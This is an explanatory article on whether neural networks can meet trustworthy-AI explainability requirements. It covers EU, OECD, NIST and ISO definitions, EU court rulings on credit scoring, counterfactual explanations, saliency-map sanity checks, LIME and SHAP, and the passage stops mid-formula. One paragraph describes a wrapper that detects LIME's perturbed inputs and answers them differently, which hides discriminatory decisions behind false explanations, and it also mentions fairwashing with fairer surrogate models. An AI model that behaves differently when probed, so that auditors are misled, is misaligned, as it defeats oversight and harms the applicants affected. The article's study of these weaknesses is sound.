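# Explaining neural networks: can trustworthy-AI requirements be met?

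## What trustworthy-AI rules mean by an explanation

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is explainable if people can get reasons for its outputs, or an account of how it works. Governments and standards bodies list explainability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with accuracy, safety, security, privacy, fairness and accountability. Their definitions cover every kind of AI, from hand-written rules to chatbots. Most AI now in wide use, including chatbots, runs on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers set by training on data rather than on rules written by a person. An engineer can look up every one of those numbers and still not know why the program gave a particular output. Some experts argue that nobody can ever explain a large network, because knowing its parts does not reveal the behaviour that emerges from them. Whether they are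 right depends partly on what counts as an explanation, and the definitions of trustworthy AI do not all require the same thing.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation that passes numbers through a series of layers. The input numbers may stand for the facts on a loan application, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. The last layer gives the output.

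Here is a made-up network, far smaller than any that a bank would use. It scores loan applicants on their income, their existing debt and the rate of past defaults in their postcode, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle layer has two units, A and B:

A = max(0, income − debt − 0.4)

B = max(0, postcode − 0.5)

score = A − 3B + 0.5

The bank lends if the score is above zero. An applicant with an income of 0.5, a debt of 0.2 and a postcode rate of 0.9 gets A = 0 and B = 0.4. Her score is −0.7, so the bank refuses the loan.

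In a real network, a training program sets these numbers. It starts with random weights and a stock of past cases, here loans that borrowers did or did not repay. It runs a case through the network and measures the error L, the gap between the score and what actually happened. It then uses calculus to find, for each weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight grew a little. The program moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, from w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and goes on to the next cases, often for millions of rounds. The resulting weights worked on the past cases, but there is no record of anyone deciding that a bad postcode should count three times as much as spare income.

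A patient reader can find the reason for the refusal in the toy network, but single weights can mislead. Income enters unit A with a weight of +1, which seems to favour higher earners, but it has no effect for this applicant because A is at zero and a modest raise would leave it there. The size of a weight also means little by itself, since doubling every number going into A and halving the weight on the way out gives the same scores. A weight's effect depends on the other weights and the input, so the reader has to follow them all at once. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and the units in their middle layers have no labels such as "income" or "postcode".

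Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, treat a complete record of a program's operation as a limiting case of explanation. For any program, this could be a printout of its memory at every step, and for a neural network, a printout of all its weights and activations (the values that its units pass on). The printout is accurate, but for all but the most trivial problems, nobody can understand or use it. They also attribute much of the disagreement about whether neural networks are explainable to people expecting different kinds of explanation. Someone content with a list of the inputs that mattered most will call a network explainable, but someone who wants to see the decision process itself will not. Their text dates from about 2018, before most of the research on reading networks' internals, but this point does not depend on how far that research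 has advanced.

### How the definitions phrase the requirement

The European text is the oldest of the main definitions. Ó Fathaigh (2019) reported in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that an independent group of experts set up by the European Commission published the guidelines on 8 April 2019. The experts made "explicability" one of their four ethical principles and transparency one of their seven requirements. They wrote that when a system significantly affects people's lives, it should be possible to demand a suitable explanation of how it reaches decisions. The explanation should be timely and suit the expertise of whoever asks, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher.

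The same experts conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For these black boxes, they asked instead for traceability (records of the data and steps behind a decision), auditability (letting outsiders examine the system), and open communication about what the system can and cannot do. The system as a whole must still respect fundamental rights, and the experts wanted more explicability where a wrong output would have worse consequences. The guidelines are not binding, and binding EU law on explanations came separately. The group's mandate ended in 2020, so the text stands as published.

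The substitutes are useful, but they don't explain why a model produced a particular output. For example, a log can show that the bank ran the fourth version of its model on the applicant's data on a Tuesday, but not why her score was −0.7.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted its own AI principles in May 2019 in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It revised the Recommendation in November 2023 and most recently on 3 May 2024. According to *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, 47 jurisdictions endorse the principles, including the European Union. The principle on transparency and explainability says that those who build or run AI systems should give people a general understanding of the systems and make them aware when they are dealing with one. They should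 also provide plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, so that those affected can understand it, and give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it.

Under the 2019 wording, people were to challenge an outcome on the basis of plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 text calls for that plain information only "where feasible and useful", but it puts no such condition on the information people need to challenge an outcome. A bank that cannot explain its network's refusal may therefore skip the explanation, but it must still give the applicant information she can use to contest the refusal. The OECD does not specify what that information is. It could be the data the bank held on her, or the model's error rate for people like her.

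In the United States, the reference text is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory. The framework is voluntary and applies to all sectors. One of its chapters, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), distinguishes three terms that other texts conflate. Transparency is the extent to which people dealing with a system can get information about it and its outputs, and so find out what happened. Explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, which shows how it reached a decision. Interpretability refers to the meaning of an output given the system's purpose, which helps people understand why the system reached that decision.

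In the refused loan example, transparency means the applicant learns that a network scored her and which data it used. Explainability would give her, or someone else, the formulas for A and B. Interpretability would tell her that the bank expects people from her postcode to default. Researchers often use "interpretability" for the study of a network's internal workings, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability.

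NIST is now revising the framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but not to explainability. NIST has also drafted guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation and took comments on them until September 2026, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Such documents serve transparency and can describe how a lending model works in general, but they don't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

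The international vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, defines explainability most narrowly, as a system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that the explanation need not include an argument that the result was the best one. A ranked list of factors would meet this definition, even if it left out how the factors worked together.

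All four texts call for explanations that people can understand. They also assume that the reasons given are the real ones. The OECD writes of the logic "that led to" a decision, and ISO of factors "influencing" it. None of the four makes the truth of an explanation a separate requirement to be checked, though an earlier NIST report does.

### Four principles and one refused loan

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable: explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits. It does not require every system to be explainable. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that it cannot lend to her because her income is too low for the amount.

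The *explanation* principle requires a system to deliver or contain evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The letter gives a reason, so it meets this requirement. Phillips and colleagues deliberately kept the principle broad, so a reason counts even if it is wrong, uninformative or impossible to follow.

An explanation is *meaningful* if its intended recipients understand it. The letter meets this requirement too, because the applicant knows what it means and that she might earn more and reapply. The bank's engineers would learn almost nothing from the same sentence. What people find meaningful also changes as they gain experience with a system, so an explanation has to be judged for a particular audience.

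*Explanation accuracy*, which other researchers call faithfulness, requires that an explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. The letter does not meet this requirement. If the applicant's income were at the top of the scale and she had no debt, the score would rise only to −0.1, which is still a refusal. If her income and debt stayed the same but the default rate of her postcode fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the score would be +0.2 and she would get the loan. A truthful letter would have named the postcode. Phillips and colleagues treat whether the refusal was a good decision as a separate matter, decision accuracy. The applicant might well have defaulted, but the reason in the letter would still be false.

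Under *Knowledge limits*, a system should operate only in the conditions its makers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier, which should report that it found no bird when given a picture of an apple. If all the past borrowers in the bank's data were salaried employees and the applicant is self-employed, the network still returns −0.7, because the arithmetic works on any three numbers. To satisfy the principle, the bank would have to add a check that recognises such applications and passes them to a loan officer. In 2021 the NIST team knew of little work on building or testing such limits.

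So a false letter can satisfy both the explanation principle and the meaningful principle. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this, and they made accuracy a separate requirement because of it. The applicant cannot tell that the letter is false, and she may spend a year raising her income only to get the same answer. Sheh and Monteath compare explaining a single decision to drawing a curve through one point on a graph. Infinitely many explanations fit the decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through the point, but only one matches the process that produced the decision. Many tools for explaining networks are post-hoc, which means that they work out an explanation afterwards, often from only the system's inputs and outputs. Readers may be unable to tell such an explanation from an account of the actual process.

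A developer can exploit this. LIME, a widely used post-hoc tool, explains a decision by running the system on many slightly altered copies of the input, fitting a simple model to the outputs and reading off how much each feature counted. The altered copies tend to look different from real data. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built a wrapper that returns a classifier's normal answers on real cases and different answers on the altered copies. A lender could use such a wrapper to keep refusing people by postcode while LIME's explanations show income and debt as the deciding factors. Aïvodji and colleagues hid the unfairness of a black box in another way, by approximating it with readable models that were much fairer than the original.

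Accuracy and intelligibility can also conflict when everyone is honest. The printout of all weights and activations is accurate, but the applicant cannot understand it. "Your postcode counted against you" is easy to understand and accurate as far as it goes, but it leaves out the threshold at 0.5 and everything about unit A. Phillips and colleagues compare this with a neuroscience professor who explains one finding in different ways to a colleague, a student and a parent. They judge accuracy relative to the level of detail the audience needs. More detail does not always help, even when the reader is willing. In experiments with models that predict house prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people more of a model's workings could hinder them, perhaps through information overload.

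How much this conflict matters depends on the model. A short list of weighted factors or a small decision tree can be explained both fully and readably. According to NIST's framework, organisations may have to give up some predictive accuracy to use such a model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that this trade-off is generally necessary, as Phillips and colleagues report, and advises against black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless someone can show that no interpretable model does as well. Her advice looks practical for a loan decision with a dozen inputs. But nobody has a decision tree that can hold a conversation or write software, so those tasks require a large network, which is hard to explain.

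The four principles are demanding, and people do not reliably meet them either. The NIST team also assessed how humans explain their own decisions and judged those explanations largely unreliable.

### Who needs the explanation

Each of the four principles leaves a blank for the audience, and at least three audiences want different things from the bank.

The applicant wants to understand the refusal and, if it was wrong, to have it reversed. Lawyers call this second interest contestability. She does not need the formulas for A and B. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output, might serve her best. She could be told that with a postcode rate of 0.6 she would have had the loan. This accurately describes the network's behaviour but reveals little about how it works inside, which also suits a bank that wants to protect its model. Sheh and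 Monteath think a merely plausible explanation is good enough in some settings, such as when a service robot has surprised its user, who wants to feel at ease with it. They insist on the true reason for compliance and for investigations after a failure. A loan refusal also requires the true reason, because the applicant will act on the reason given in the letter or dispute it.

Engineers and security testers, by contrast, will put up with length and jargon, but they need an explanation to be accurate because they may otherwise repair the wrong thing. They also care less about a single decision than about the many future ones. Sheh and Monteath use the example of an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge will want to know which features of the image misled it and how it learned to rely on them, since this may show where else it will make the same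 mistake. Post-hoc explanations are weak here because they may match the system on every case examined but differ from it on others, and in general the only way to find those others is to keep testing. Attackers are looking for the same untested inputs. Phillips and colleagues note that full explanations are risky too, because an account of the system's inner workings that helps testers can also expose its weaknesses to others.

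A regulator asks whether a system meets the rules for everyone it affects, and much of the evidence for that need not explain any single output. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, introduced a framework for examining banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions, in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026). The title follows a White House order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). The framework's sixteen components include testing, documentation, performance monitoring, internal audit and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). A bank could use more intensive controls where a failure would do more harm, and a simple program that can move money may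 rank as riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts text.

This is close to what the EU experts proposed as substitutes for an explanation. The advocacy group Better Markets objected that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Both sides have a point. An examiner who compares refusals across thousands of applications could discover that a bank turns down whole postcodes, without examining the network's internals. No single applicant could see that from her letter. But a bank might pass that examination and still send one applicant a reason that had nothing to do with her refusal.

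The nine cases below range from a refused phone contract to a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions. For each, the questions are who needs the explanation, which of the four principles it satisfies, and whether other evidence would serve that person just as well.

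## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation in EU law

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. Her dispute over the reasons reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. The judges, who refer to her as CK, do not describe the program behind her score as a neural network, but the same rules cover both a simple table of points and a network with billions of weights.

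### From the credit check to the court

CK's rating came from a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether anyone had a right to one.

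The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019. By then it had told her little except that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in her score. The court's decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, found that the agency had already done enough, although CK had received no new information. CK then took the city to court.

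The court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give CK. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court had reason to want a check, because the agency had told CK that her credit standing was very good, yet its assessment had led the phone company to refuse her a contract costing €10 a month.

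### What the company has to explain

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The judges derived it from the right to contest a decision, because people cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

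A company does not meet this duty by supplying a complex formula or algorithm, or a detailed description of every step. The bank with the small lending network could not comply by sending its refused applicant the formulas for units A and B. Unlike the EU's expert group and the OECD, the Court made no exception for systems that are too complicated to explain, so a company cannot use that as an excuse. At a minimum, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

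The word "actually" makes it a legal duty for the explanation to be accurate, which the main definitions of trustworthy AI only assume. If a bank attributes a refusal to low income when its network relied on the postcode, it has not explained the procedure it applied. In CK's case, if the agency did produce two different results, it must explain why they differed.

The judges also suggested, without making it a rule, that for profiling like CK's the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the judgment, because a statement that CK would have passed with a different address may be true and useful but does not describe a procedure.

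If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The formula and the comparison scores may help CK even if she never sees them, because an official can use them to check whether the short explanation she receives is true. With a large network, the official would learn little from reading the weights and would need to run the model on test cases.

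### When a score counts as a decision

CK could demand an explanation from the agency, although the phone company had refused her the contract, because of an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had turned down a woman called OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for details, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the decisions.

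If that had settled the matter, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. The lender had made the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made a decision.

The judges closed this gap on 7 December 2023 by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. They observed that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low (quoted in Cloisters, *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). They also noted the risk that, if the score counted only as preparation, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them (quoted in Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). But a lender whose staff really weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside Article 22.

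### Two newer rights

Two newer laws also cover decisions in which a person takes part. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. Under its Article 86, as summarised in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), those who use a listed system to support decisions must give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The second law, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, lets a consumer ask a lender to explain an automated credit assessment, listen to her view and review the decision (Article 18(8)).

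| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those a machine takes alone, with legal or similarly serious effects | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with similar effects | Consumer credit decisions that involve automated processing of personal data |
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the processing, which can be a credit agency | The organisation that uses the system and takes the decision | The lender |
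| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing |
| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026 on paper, but perhaps December 2027 in practice | 20 November 2026 |

The directive would help the applicant for a bank loan but not CK, because it does not count an ordinary phone contract, with monthly payments for a continuing service, as credit.

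It is unclear whether anyone can enforce Article 86 before 2 December 2027. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the central rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, but they include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the developer's duty to supply the instructions that a bank would need to write an explanation.

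Under the amended Act, high-risk systems already on the market by the postponed date also remain exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring network in 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to give an explanation under the AI Act. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main law for fully automated refusals.

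### Explaining a refusal without opening the network

The Court's hint about different personal data describes a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this method in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without opening the black box. For a refused applicant x, they look for an altered applicant x′ who is as similar as possible but gets the desired output y′. The search minimises

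λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, d is the distance between the two applicants, and λ sets how much it matters to reach the desired output. The search program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The refused loan applicant from earlier has an income of 0.5, debt of 0.2 and a postcode rate of 0.9. Someone who has never seen the formulas can find her counterfactual by submitting altered applications. With the highest possible income and no debt, she is still refused. With her own income and debt and a postcode rate of 0.5, she gets the loan. The bank refuses at 0.7, lends at 0.6 and 0.65, and refuses at 0.675. After these six queries, the bank can tell her that she would have got the loan if her postcode's default rate had been 0.65 instead of 0.9.

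The same approach works on a network with billions of weights, since it needs only inputs and outputs. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that counterfactuals take little computation and are easy to understand. At some point between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about how past events could have gone differently.

But there are many true counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which one the applicant sees. It could also tell her that she would have got the loan with the highest income, no debt and a postcode rate of 0.85. That is true (the score would be +0.05), but it suggests that her finances were the main problem. Even an honest bank may get different answers from different searches. Sovrano and colleagues rated DiCE, a common counterfactual tool, on a scale of one to five. They gave it a five for naming only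 inputs that matter but a one for stability, partly because its search starts at random points. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, revised from a chatbot's first estimates, so they are only a rough guide.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

The applicant could act on her counterfactual by moving house. Researchers call this recourse, which assumes that the refusal was right. She may instead believe that she would have repaid the loan and want the bank to reverse its decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, studied what evidence she would need to get it reversed.

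They begin with the bank's own aim, which is to lend to people who will repay. Let y = 1 if the applicant would repay and y = 0 if she would not. The *normatively correct* decision is then d* = y, where 1 means lending and 0 means refusing. Since nobody can observe y in advance, the bank has to rely on probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with her data x repays, and let τ be the lowest probability the bank will accept, say 80%. The *epistemically correct* decision, meaning the right one given the data, is

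d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0.

The bank does not know p(x) either. It has the network's estimate p̂ and its own record of her data, x̃, which may contain mistakes. The decision it actually takes is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0.

In the example, a score of zero stands for an estimate of 80%.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). If 85% of people with the applicant's income, debt and postcode repay their loans, which is above the bank's 80% threshold, the bank made an epistemic error in refusing her. If only 60% do, the refusal was epistemically correct, even though she may well be one of the 60%. Both definitions use the bank's own standards, so they do not cover the objection that a bank should not judge people by their postcode at all, or that the threshold is too strict.

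### Why common explanations only reveal an error nearby

An explanation can show that a decision was wrong only if the applicant adds something she knows about lending. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that what she adds is correct and ask what follows from it.

Suppose she is right that two borrowers who differ only in their postcode's default rate, 0.9 against 0.65, should get the same decision. The bank would refuse one and lend to the other, so it must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the loan rather than the refusal. They call a decision *somewhere contestable* if the model would decide wrongly for at least one person within a small distance ε of the applicant. They prove that a decision is somewhere contestable if a counterfactual conflicts with a correct rule of equal treatment, but they also give an example in which the bank is right to refuse the applicant.

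Using a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, the researchers found that their model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. It makes no sense for a larger loan to be safer, but the mistake may have been accepting the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one. The researchers chose the most extreme case among the refused applicants and deliberately used an overly complex decision tree. It was right 68% of the time, while a bank that lent to everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The case therefore illustrates the logic well but does not show how often real lenders make such errors.

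LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose the bank retrains its network, and LIME indicates that more debt would raise the applicant's score. If more debt never makes repayment more likely, and LIME's simple model fits closely enough, some of the network's estimates near her must be wrong. But the decision may still be right, for example if the network puts her chance of repaying at 40% when it is really 60%, since both are below the 80% the bank requires.

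Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with a model that uses a single input, which can be read as income. The true chance of repayment equals the income, p(x) = x, and the bank lends when the estimated chance is above 50%. For incomes of 0.5 and more, the model's estimate is p̂(x) = 2 − 2x, which falls as income rises. LIME would correctly show an applicant with an income of 0.6 that earning more would lower her estimate. Yet her estimated chance of 80% and her true chance of 60% are both above 50%, so the bank is right to lend to her. The bank also decides correctly for everyone whose income is within 0.1 of hers.

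The tool Anchors looks for a condition, called an anchor, under which the decision almost never changes. In the toy network, one anchor is a postcode rate of at least 0.87, because the bank then refuses whatever the income and debt. If the highest income and no debt are sufficient grounds for a loan anywhere, the bank is wrong to refuse a neighbour who has both, but this does not settle whether it was wrong to refuse an applicant with an income of 0.5. If a correct rule did cover the applicant, the rule and the refusal alone would show that the bank was wrong, so the anchor would add nothing to her case.

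### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case. The first comes from training the network again. A different random start produces different weights, and networks that are equally accurate overall can disagree about one person. Suppose the bank trains 100 of them, and 65 would refuse her while 35 would lend. If lending is the right decision, 65% of them are wrong about her, and if refusing is right, 35% are. Either way, if the bank picked its network at random from such a set and her data are correct,

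probability of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that lend, share that refuse) = 35%.

This shows that the outcome depended heavily on chance, which is a reason to review the case. But the bound, the weakest of the three, can never exceed 50%, so by itself it cannot show that the refusal was probably wrong.

A mistake in her data is much stronger evidence. Perhaps the bank used the postcode of an old address, and the rate where she lives now is 0.6. With the correct figure, she would get the loan under the bank's own model. The bank could then defend the refusal only by questioning the model it relies on. To make this argument, she needs the data the bank used and the model's output for the corrected figure.

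Finally, she can offer facts that the model never considered, such as ten years of rent paid on time. A decision can be right given her income, debt and postcode but wrong once the bank takes her rent record into account. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, the best possible decisions based on more information are wrong no more often than those based on less. But the bank has no model that includes her rent payments, so she has to persuade a person that they matter enough to change the decision, and the two sides may end up negotiating.

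None of this evidence requires anyone to understand the network's internal workings. The bank needs to run its model on altered data, train some alternative models and have an employee with the authority to change the result. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training many models takes work, that outsiders who can query a model may learn its secrets, and that someone has to read what applicants send in.

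### The case for the right as it stands

These results cast doubt on the Court's hint. The judges based the right to an explanation on the right to contest a decision, but a counterfactual alone rarely gives an applicant enough to win. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that companies should not be able to satisfy the GDPR with counterfactuals alone. Huang and Grote reach a similar view. They argue that a counterfactual is an inefficient way to find a fault in the data or the computation, and they propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves.

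Huang and Grote review other critics who object to the right itself. Some think it holds algorithms to a standard of transparency that companies, public bodies and even scientists do not otherwise meet. Others, including Grote in earlier work, doubt that laypeople know enough statistics to use most of these explanations. Counterfactuals largely avoid both objections because they are easy to provide and can be understood without statistics.

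The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the right to an explanation because people need explanations to speak up for themselves in an informed way. Besides an explanation, the GDPR gives the applicant access to her data, under the opening words of Article 15(1), and lets her put her view to a human being, under Article 22(3). A counterfactual can show her what to check first. If she learns that the decision depended on a postcode rate of 0.9, she knows to check her address before she argues about her income. Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR as already covering all three kinds of evidence, but the judgment in CK's case does not require companies to train alternative models or let people query them.

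An explanation also supports objections unrelated to the prediction's accuracy. An applicant who learns that she was refused because of her postcode can complain of discrimination or ask whether the score was lawful. German law, for example, bans scores calculated from address data alone. The proofs about nearby errors take the bank's own standards as given, so they do not affect these objections.

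The main weakness of the right is how long it takes to enforce. CK won in October 2019, but more than five years later the court in Vienna still had not decided what the agency had to tell her.

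## Saliency maps that did not depend on the model

EU law requires a company to explain the procedure it actually applied, but a company that uses a neural network first needs a tool to find out what that procedure was. The most common tools are feature attributions, which give each input a score for its share in the output. In 2018, a team based mostly at Google Brain tested whether these scores depend on the network and found that, for two of the tools, they hardly did.

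### Scrambling the network

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, with the same shape as the image, that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which is how fast the network's score S for a label such as "bird" would change if pixel x became slightly brighter. There are many variants, including Guided Backprop, which computes gradients backwards through the layers and sets negative ones to zero along the way. GradCAM uses the network's last image-filtering layer and highlights broad regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together.

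Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output to the input. After each step they recomputed the maps for the same photographs. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map of what it had learned should have changed beyond recognition. The gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same throughout.

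In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images, which showed handwritten digits or items of clothing. They then trained networks until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of these images. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

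These results disqualify a method as an explanation of the model. If a network that recognises birds and one that recognises nothing produce the same map, the map is no evidence of how the first network recognises birds. An engineer checking the map for a fault would see nothing wrong. The maps are still persuasive because they trace the bird's outline, which is where a person would look. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar maps from an edge detector, an image-processing filter that involves no trained model.

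Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies them by the pixel values. The bird stayed visible in its maps after several rounds of scrambling because the pixel values contain the outline. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone who only looked at the maps could easily have missed this change.

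The test results for particular methods have not held in every setting. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop passed. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the conclusions for images do not carry over directly to text. The test is still used, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applied it to the maps of a new image classifier. A method that fails on some task should not be trusted there, but passing shows only that a method depends on the model, and its scores may still be wrong.

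### How LIME and Shapley values work

Banks and hospitals mostly have tables of facts rather than photographs, and for those the best-known tools are LIME and SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. Suppose a classifier has assigned an online post to the topic "atheism". LIME then takes these steps:

1. It turns the post into a list of yes/no inputs, one for each word.
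2. It makes many copies of the post, each with some words deleted at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives each copy z a weight of exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original post x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. It picks a small number of words and fits a weighted sum of them to the recorded probabilities, with the closest copies counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

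Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that was right about 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, which could not be seen from its accuracy. So an approximate explanation can be enough to expose a bad model. They also named cases where LIME must fail. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can express that, and if its output is strongly nonlinear near the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit.

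SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to a model's inputs. The calculation starts from a baseline, which stands for knowing nothing about the case, and switches the inputs to their real values one at a time. Each input gets the change in output that it causes, averaged over every possible order of switching. Written out, the Shapley value of input i is

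φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other way of adding up scores has three properties at once: the scores and the baseline output sum to the actual output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. With 20 inputs there are over a million sets, so in practice programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

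Both tools have to run the model on made-up cases, which can be unrealistic. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

A more basic difficulty appears even with two yes/no inputs. One bank lends only to people who have both a job and a clean credit record. Another lends to anyone who has either. An applicant has both, so both banks lend to her. The baseline is zero, meaning no job and no clean record.

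| Inputs switched on | Bank that needs both | Bank that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Job only | 0 | 1 |
| Clean record only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, the formula for the job shrinks to

φ(job) = ½ [f(job) − f(neither)] + ½ [f(both) − f(record)]

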